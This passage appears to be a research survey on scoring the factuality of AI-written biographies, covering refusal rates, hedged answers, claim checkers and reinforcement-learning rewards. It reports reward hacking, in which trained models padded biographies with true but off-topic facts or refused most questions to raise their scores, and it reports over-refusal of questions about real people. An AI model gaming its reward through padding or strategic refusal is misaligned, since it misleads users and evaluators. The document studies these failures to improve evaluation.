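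The overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish correct refusals from false ones. A third model might refuse to write about 25 well-known people and 25 obscure ones, giving it the same 50% refusal rate as B. If it otherwise wrote like A, it would make half as many true claims and half as many false ones as A, with the same precision of 0.60. The evaluator should report refusal rates separately for well-known and obscure people.

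#### Invented people

For invented people, refusing is always correct, unless the prompt asks for fiction. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses biographies of fictional people as trap questions, to test whether measures of uncertainty work on them. HalluLens has a similar test with invented animals, plants, medicines, businesses and other things, but not people. It measures how often a model describes them as if they were real. The last column below is the share of prompts for which the model did not, and the first two columns are false refusals, all in percent:

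| Model | Refused, short questions | Refused, LongWiki | Didn't accept invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 22.7 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 8.9 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 0.7 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 0.1 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 0.1 | 13.6 |

The ideal model would have low figures in the first two columns and a high one in the last. Llama 3.1 405B was best at rejecting invented things, but it also refused more than half of the short questions about real ones. GPT-4o almost never refused a question about something real, but it described 42% of the invented things as if they existed. Newer models may do better at both.

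An evaluator should exclude invented people from the averages for precision and F1@K. No claim about an invented person can be supported, so every biography of one would score zero, and so would every refusal unless refusals earned credit. If refusals did earn credit, the ranking of the models would depend on how many invented names the test contained.

Inventing a person is also harder than inventing a plant, because almost any plausible human name belongs to somebody. Bang and colleagues made up species names by mixing parts of real ones and checked the results against a database. For people, it helps to add details to the prompt, such as a nationality and a sport, and search for the combination to check that no real person matches. A model has handled the prompt well if it mentions a real person with the same name but explains that it knows of no such athlete. Several models should supply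 the names, because Bang and colleagues found that models often recognise their own inventions as false.

#### Refusals for other reasons

Some refusals have nothing to do with a lack of knowledge. The Gemma models refused to give information about any medicine, so Bang and colleagues recorded the models as accepting none of the invented ones. A model that refuses to write about private individuals would get the same perfect result on invented names. Testing it on comparable real people as well would reveal this. Refusing on privacy grounds may be justified, but the evaluator should count such refusals separately.

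#### Shared names

If several people share the name in the prompt, the best reply may be to ask which one the user means, which is neither a biography nor a refusal. *PassiveQA* (2026), a system that answers questions from a store of facts, makes a related distinction between queries that are too vague and queries for which the needed information is missing, and gives a different reason for refusing in each case.

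If the model asks for clarification, the evaluator can reply with the person's profession and score what the model writes next. If the test allows the model only one reply, requests for clarification need their own category. But if the prompt already identifies the person, such a request is effectively a false refusal.

#### Models with web search

PerplexityAI refused 9.3% of the FActScore prompts even though it could search the web and every person in the sample had a Wikipedia page. For a model with search, whether a refusal is correct depends mainly on what sources exist and much less on what the model learned in training. Refusing is still right if a thorough search finds only other people with the same name, or one page of doubtful reliability.

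The grading instructions in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) count "Without researching the web, I cannot answer this question" as an abstention. This reply is reasonable from a model without web access, but it should count as a false refusal if the model had a search tool, didn't use it, and would have found enough material by searching.

#### The wording of the prompt

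Refusal rates also depend on whether the prompt lists refusal as one of the allowed replies. Moon gave short questions to 12 versions of small open models and told them to abstain unless they were at least 75% likely to be right. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions, and on 91% when the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

The stated threshold itself had almost no effect. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule would never abstain less often at a higher threshold. Without the line, all 12 versions scored below zero at the 75% threshold, where each wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, so abstaining every time would have scored higher.

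Larger models may follow such rules better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. For biographies, an evaluator should at least give every model the same prompt and publish its exact wording.

### Partial refusals

Many replies fall between a refusal and a biography. When asked about an invented plant called *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model gave its genus, described it as a flowering plant from Mexico, and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. HalluLens counts a reply as acceptance if it treats the invented thing as real, so this reply would count even though it sounds cautious.

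Published judging rules differ on whether a hedged answer counts as a refusal. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests how models handle unanswerable questions, lists expressions of high uncertainty among possible abstentions in its instructions to the judge. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions for models with search. But *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests systems that answer questions about their surroundings, counts a hedged guess such as "Most likely red" as an answer. A response like "I'm really not sure, but she may have been a chemist" could therefore count as a refusal under the *AbstentionBench* rules, but is an answer under those in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*.

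For biographies the stricter definition of a refusal works better. If a reply makes even one checkable claim about the person that wasn't in the prompt, the evaluator can score that claim, so the reply should count as a biography. Common cases would then be:

| Reply | Classification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no information about her" | Refusal | Apply the chosen convention |
| An apology, then a full biography | Biography | Ignore the apology and score the claims |
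| Two facts, then "that is all I know" | Biography | Score the two claims |
| "Which Anna Berg do you mean?" | Request for clarification | Give her profession and score the next reply |
| "[Name] was born in [year]" | Failed biography | Score zero |

The last case follows *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, whose grader marks placeholders as incorrect answers, not as abstentions.

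Sentences about how much is known about a person shouldn't go through the claim checker. PerplexityAI wrote that the life of the Romanian activist Zamfir Arbore "is not well-documented". Min and colleagues' data lists this as an unsupported claim, so admitting to a lack of information lowered the system's precision.

Very short biographies can distort averages even if the evaluator classifies them correctly. Suppose model B wrote one sentence with a single true claim about each obscure person instead of refusing. Its mean precision over written biographies would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and its response rate from 50% to 100%. Its mean F1@32 would rise only from 0.44 to 0.47, because each one-claim biography scores 2/33, or 0.06. The response rate is therefore easy to misread unless it is reported with the number of true claims per person.

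A refusal can contain useful information, such as why the model can't answer or what it would need to know. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores these explanations separately. In a sample of 100 explanations, half of which its judge model had accepted, the judge agreed with people on 86. The two people labelling them agreed on 94 before discussing the rest. When the judge and people disagreed, the judge was usually stricter, often rejecting explanations that people found useful. An evaluator of biographies could add a similar score for refusals, but a helpful explanation shouldn't raise recall, because it covers no facts about the person.

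Finally, the evaluator needs a reliable way to detect refusals. Min and colleagues used fixed rules, which can miss refusals with unusual wording. Bang and colleagues used a language model, which correctly classified 96.67% of responses as refusals or answers in a check on the short questions.

Small errors in detecting refusals matter more when the evaluator leaves refusals out of the average. If the detector misses five of B's 50 refusals and the program gives them a precision of zero, B's average falls from 0.90 to 45/55, or 0.82. If refusals are scored as zero, B's average stays at 0.45, because the missed refusals would have scored zero anyway. Treating a real biography as a refusal affects both averages. Before publishing either average, someone should read all the replies with no supported claims and a sample of those the detector marked as refusals.

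## Training and comparing models on these scores

Researchers also use these scores as rewards to train models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training also makes unintended behaviors more common if they easily raise the score, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

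If the reward is precision, a model can easily raise its score by saying less. A reward based on F1@K makes this harder. In an early example, *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) counted an answer as good if its F1@100 was above 0.75, which takes more than 60 claims even if all are true. But neither precision nor F1@K prevents a model from making true statements about something other than the person in the biography.

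### True statements about something else

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering factual questions. (They are not the group behind GAMUT.) Their reward has three parts:

Reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is nearly the same as precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second grows with the number of supported claims. In the third, W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the influence of detail and relevance. S and T come from VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results.

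Chen and colleagues trained the model with several settings of the weights and tested each version on six sets of prompts, including the 183 FActScore biographies. GPT-4o compared the answers with the untrained model's, and the win rate is how often it preferred the trained model. These are averages over all six sets:

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
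|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

When precision was the only reward, the model made fewer claims in total, but the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This may be partly because the reward adds 1 to the denominator, so an answer with a single true claim earns only 1/2, while one with 20 true claims earns 20/21. GPT-4o still preferred the untrained model's answers more than half the time. Adding a small reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the trained model's win rate fell to 36.9%.

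The answers had drifted off the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model about Leon Wildes, the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then said it could say more about immigration law, and listed many correct facts about that instead.

General statements like these raise both precision and the number of claims, because a model is more likely to be right about a profession than about one of its members. Suppose biography B of the scientist, which has 24 supported claims out of 30, gains 20 true statements about what chemists do. Its precision rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and its F1@32 from 0.77 to 0.94, but the reader learns nothing more about the scientist.

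The relevance term can offset the gain from padding, but only when that gain is small. In B's case, padding raises the first part of the reward from 24/31 to 44/51, a gain of 0.09. If the judge then stops preferring the answer, the model loses 0.1, so padding lowers the total reward. But suppose the model can get only three of 20 claims right about an obscure athlete, which scores 3/21, or 0.14. Twenty true statements about her sport would score 20/21, or 0.95, a gain much larger than the 0.1 loss. A relevance term of this size therefore probably works least well for little-known people.

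The last row of the table shows that S and T alone can make training look more successful than it was. With the heavier weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than before training and its precision was 22 points higher, but its win rate was only 45.7%.

On biographies alone, the version trained on precision and relevance raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims per biography from 10.3 to 14.8, and it reached a win rate of 59.8%. These are good results, but VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final scores, and no people checked the answers.

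Win rates don't reliably measure factual accuracy either. In the same study, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek R1's biographies to DeepSeek V3's 60.3% of the time, even though R1's had lower precision (31.8% against 39.8%) and fewer supported claims (19.0 against 24.0).

### A checklist of what the model already knows

Li and colleagues, whose truth-only reward made answers more precise but less complete, combined it with a checklist. Before training, the base model answers each prompt eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia, keeps the supported ones, and removes duplicates and unimportant facts. During training, a judge compares each new answer with the resulting checklist and marks every fact as consistent, contradictory or missing:

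Recall reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

Measuring recall against the true facts found across a model's drafts ties the score to what the model knows. Suppose its eight drafts about an athlete contain six true facts between them, while its eight drafts about a head of state contain 70. A biography of the athlete that states all six gets full marks for recall, so this reward doesn't encourage the model to invent more. With a fixed target of K = 32, the same biography would get only 6/32 for recall.

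Each model has its own checklist, so a model with only the athlete's nationality and sport on its list could get full marks by stating those two facts. The recall reward measures how much of a model's own knowledge its biography includes. This suits training, but comparing the completeness of different models' biographies requires a common list.

The checklist also can't penalise false claims on topics it doesn't cover, so Li and colleagues added a precision reward, the share of consistent facts among those marked consistent or contradictory, and a truthfulness reward from a small model trained on the checked claims. None of these rewards requires a search during training, so scoring an answer took about two seconds, compared with almost 11 for FActScore.

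The results for Qwen2.5-14B depend heavily on the weights. The win rates are against the untrained model:

| Reward | FActScore, biographies (%) | Recall@32, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 0.678 | 95.0 |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2 | 0.681 | 94.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 0.369 | 36.8 |

The last model looks best on FActScore alone, but the third model kept most of its gain in precision without losing recall on LongWiki. The main results don't include a count of supported claims for the biographies, so they don't show whether the biographies also became more complete.

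It is also unclear how much the checklist adds to a simple count of claims. In another comparison, Li and colleagues started from a version of the model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. Further training with FActScore as the reward raised its F1@32 on LongWiki from 0.494 to 0.510. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised this to 0.610, and the full checklist method reached 0.651. On Factory, a harder set of questions, FActScore plus the claim count scored slightly higher than the checklist method, with an F1@64 of 0.247 against 0.242.

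### Adding precision to a coverage reward

Rewards based only on coverage have the opposite problem, because a model can raise them by writing more. Many researchers now train models on rubrics, which are lists of weighted requirements that an answer should meet. The usual reward is the weighted share of requirements met, which is a form of recall.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with this reward and with their own, FORK. FORK splits an answer into sentences, and a judge model identifies which sentences help meet each requirement. Each requirement is worth one credit, split equally among the sentences that help meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the F-score of this precision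 and recall.

Suppose three sentences in a biography all say that the scientist won a medal. Each gets a third of the credit. If the threshold is 0.5 and the sentences meet no other requirement, all three count as unnecessary, although a single sentence would have earned full credit.

Applied to claims instead of sentences, this is close to the textbook definition of precision, which gave B an F1 of 0.40. Adding the 20 statements about chemists would lower that F1 to 0.29, whereas it raised F1@32. But a true and important fact missing from the list would also count as padding, so FORK needs a more complete list than an ordinary recall score does.

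On the medical questions, Ryu and colleagues found:

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

The lengths are probably in characters. Training on coverage alone made the answers nearly four times as long, and the judge almost always preferred the untrained model's answers. The abstract compares FORK's 68.0% win rate with the 10.6% win rate of an improved coverage reward. Weighting recall slightly more (β = 1.25) raised FORK's recall to 35.8%, as high as with coverage alone, while precision was still 49.0%.

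When Ryu and colleagues rewarded the ordinary average of precision and recall instead of the harmonic mean, precision rose to 55.3% but recall fell to 26.2%, because the model could make up for low recall with high precision.

On a separate set of research questions, FORK had lower recall than coverage alone (58.9% compared with 64.4%), though its win rate was far higher. Ryu and colleagues didn't test biographies, and their judge model labels sentences as correct or incorrect without access to sources. For little-known people, that step would need evidence from a search.

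### Five methods on the same biographies

The studies so far each tested their own methods, with their own models and prompts. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods, all starting from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by precision, and FactAlign trains on answers marked good or bad by F1@100. KnowRL rewards correct short answers and gives some credit for refusals. FactGRPO is the name Amatya and colleagues use for Chen and colleagues' method. FAITH estimates whether the model has the knowledge to answer and adjusts the reward to match.

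All the models answered the same prompts. Answers could have up to 1,024 tokens, or 512 for FAITH, which never reached its limit. VeriScore checked each claim against ten web search results, and a language model judged whether the claim was relevant. The table covers 490 biographies, and the last two columns give scores after filtering out irrelevant claims:

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
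|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

The untrained model made the most supported claims. Only FAITH, whose biographies were three words long, had higher unfiltered precision than the untrained model. KnowRL's drop was the only statistically significant change in unfiltered precision.

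FAITH's short biographies may result from an earlier training stage rather than from its reward. Before reinforcement learning, the method trains the model on short answers to quiz-like questions, and the biographies had already shrunk to three words by the end of that stage. The later training left them at that length. An evaluator who sees precision rise after training should therefore check the length of the biographies after every stage.

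FactGRPO's result is much weaker than the published one but doesn't refute it, because Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A full-length run might do better. Their first run, without the relevance term, raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points and lowered the number of supported claims from 12.1 to 10.9. They also trained each method only once, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

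That first run did produce biographies that changed the subject. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reply received 0.93 on the precision part of the reward, a score that requires at least 13 claims. Because it makes no checkable claim about Suarez, an evaluator should record it as a refusal and leave its statements about gardening out of the average. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, a New Zealand textile conservator, the model called her a singer and went on to describe the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

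Among the models that wrote at length, the share of biographies containing such filler, meaning supported but irrelevant claims, ranged from 36% to 46%. FactGRPO was at the low end, with 36%. Its reward does increase with filler, but these figures don't show that the short training run made filler more common.

A model can also raise its score by refusing, as KnowRL's own test shows. A correct answer scores 2 points, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores 3p − 1 on average, which is less than a refusal scores whenever p is below 2/3. Amatya and colleagues gave the published KnowRL model 500 short questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 5.71%, up from 2.00% before training, but its refusal rate had risen from 10% to 93% and its number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

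### Choices that move the scores more than training

The differences between the five methods are small compared with the effects of Amatya and colleagues' scoring procedure. Some of these effects come from splitting the text into claims. In one biography, VeriScore extracted two nearly identical claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader and counted both as supported. The excerpt also has one other supported claim and one unsupported claim, so its precision is 3/4. Merging the duplicates would reduce it to 2/3. VeriScore also listed bare song titles by the singer Mindy Smith as supported claims, although a title alone isn't a claim. When it processed the same responses twice, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

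FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the untrained model with web evidence, but higher precision with each person's Wikipedia article as the source. Only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. With Wikipedia, KnowRL remained significantly less precise than the untrained model, and FAITH still had the highest precision.

Filtering out irrelevant claims moves the same two methods above the untrained model. This may be partly because a person's own article rarely supports general statements about their profession, so checking claims against it removes some filler too. But this check also removes true facts about the person that are missing from the article. For the untrained model, supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography, far more than the 1.4 that the relevance filter removed.

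The choice of K also affects the results. Amatya and colleagues originally set K to the median number of claims, which ranged from 5 to 29 depending on which models they included. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K from 0.442 to 0.331 on the same biographies. Apart from FAITH's precision on its very short biographies, the only significant improvement in the table is FactGRPO's filtered F1@20, which is 0.017 above the untrained model's. That improvement was no longer significant with K = 23.

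How answers without any claims are scored can have an even larger effect. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when such answers scored zero and 0.781 when Amatya and colleagues left them out. Leaving them out would move FAITH from last to first among the six models.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all claims, the untrained model's precision would be about 0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35, or 0.57. This is a rough estimate, because the sample wasn't representative and included prompts other than biographies. Still, the correction is several times larger than any gap between the models that wrote full biographies. It would leave their order unchanged only if VeriScore made the same kinds of mistakes at similar rates for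 each model.

The relevance filter was less reliable than the fact checker. The two researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The filtered scores therefore probably overstate how much of the text was off topic.

### Error rates in developers' reports

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its tests. An error rate in a system card needs a count of correct answers or claims beside it, for the same reason that precision does. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* describes a 2025 example. OpenAI's o3 made false claims 33% of the time in one test, twice the rate of the older o1. It was also the most accurate of the three models compared, because it made more claims overall and so got more right and more wrong.

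For short questions, the shares of correct and unsure answers are enough to calculate the error rate. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. If every other answer was wrong, the error rate was 27.0% of all questions and 31% of those it answered.

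A biography doesn't answer a fixed number of questions, so a developer would have to report the average number of supported and unsupported claims per person, along with the refusal rate. This takes no extra testing, since the checker already has to count those claims to calculate an error rate.
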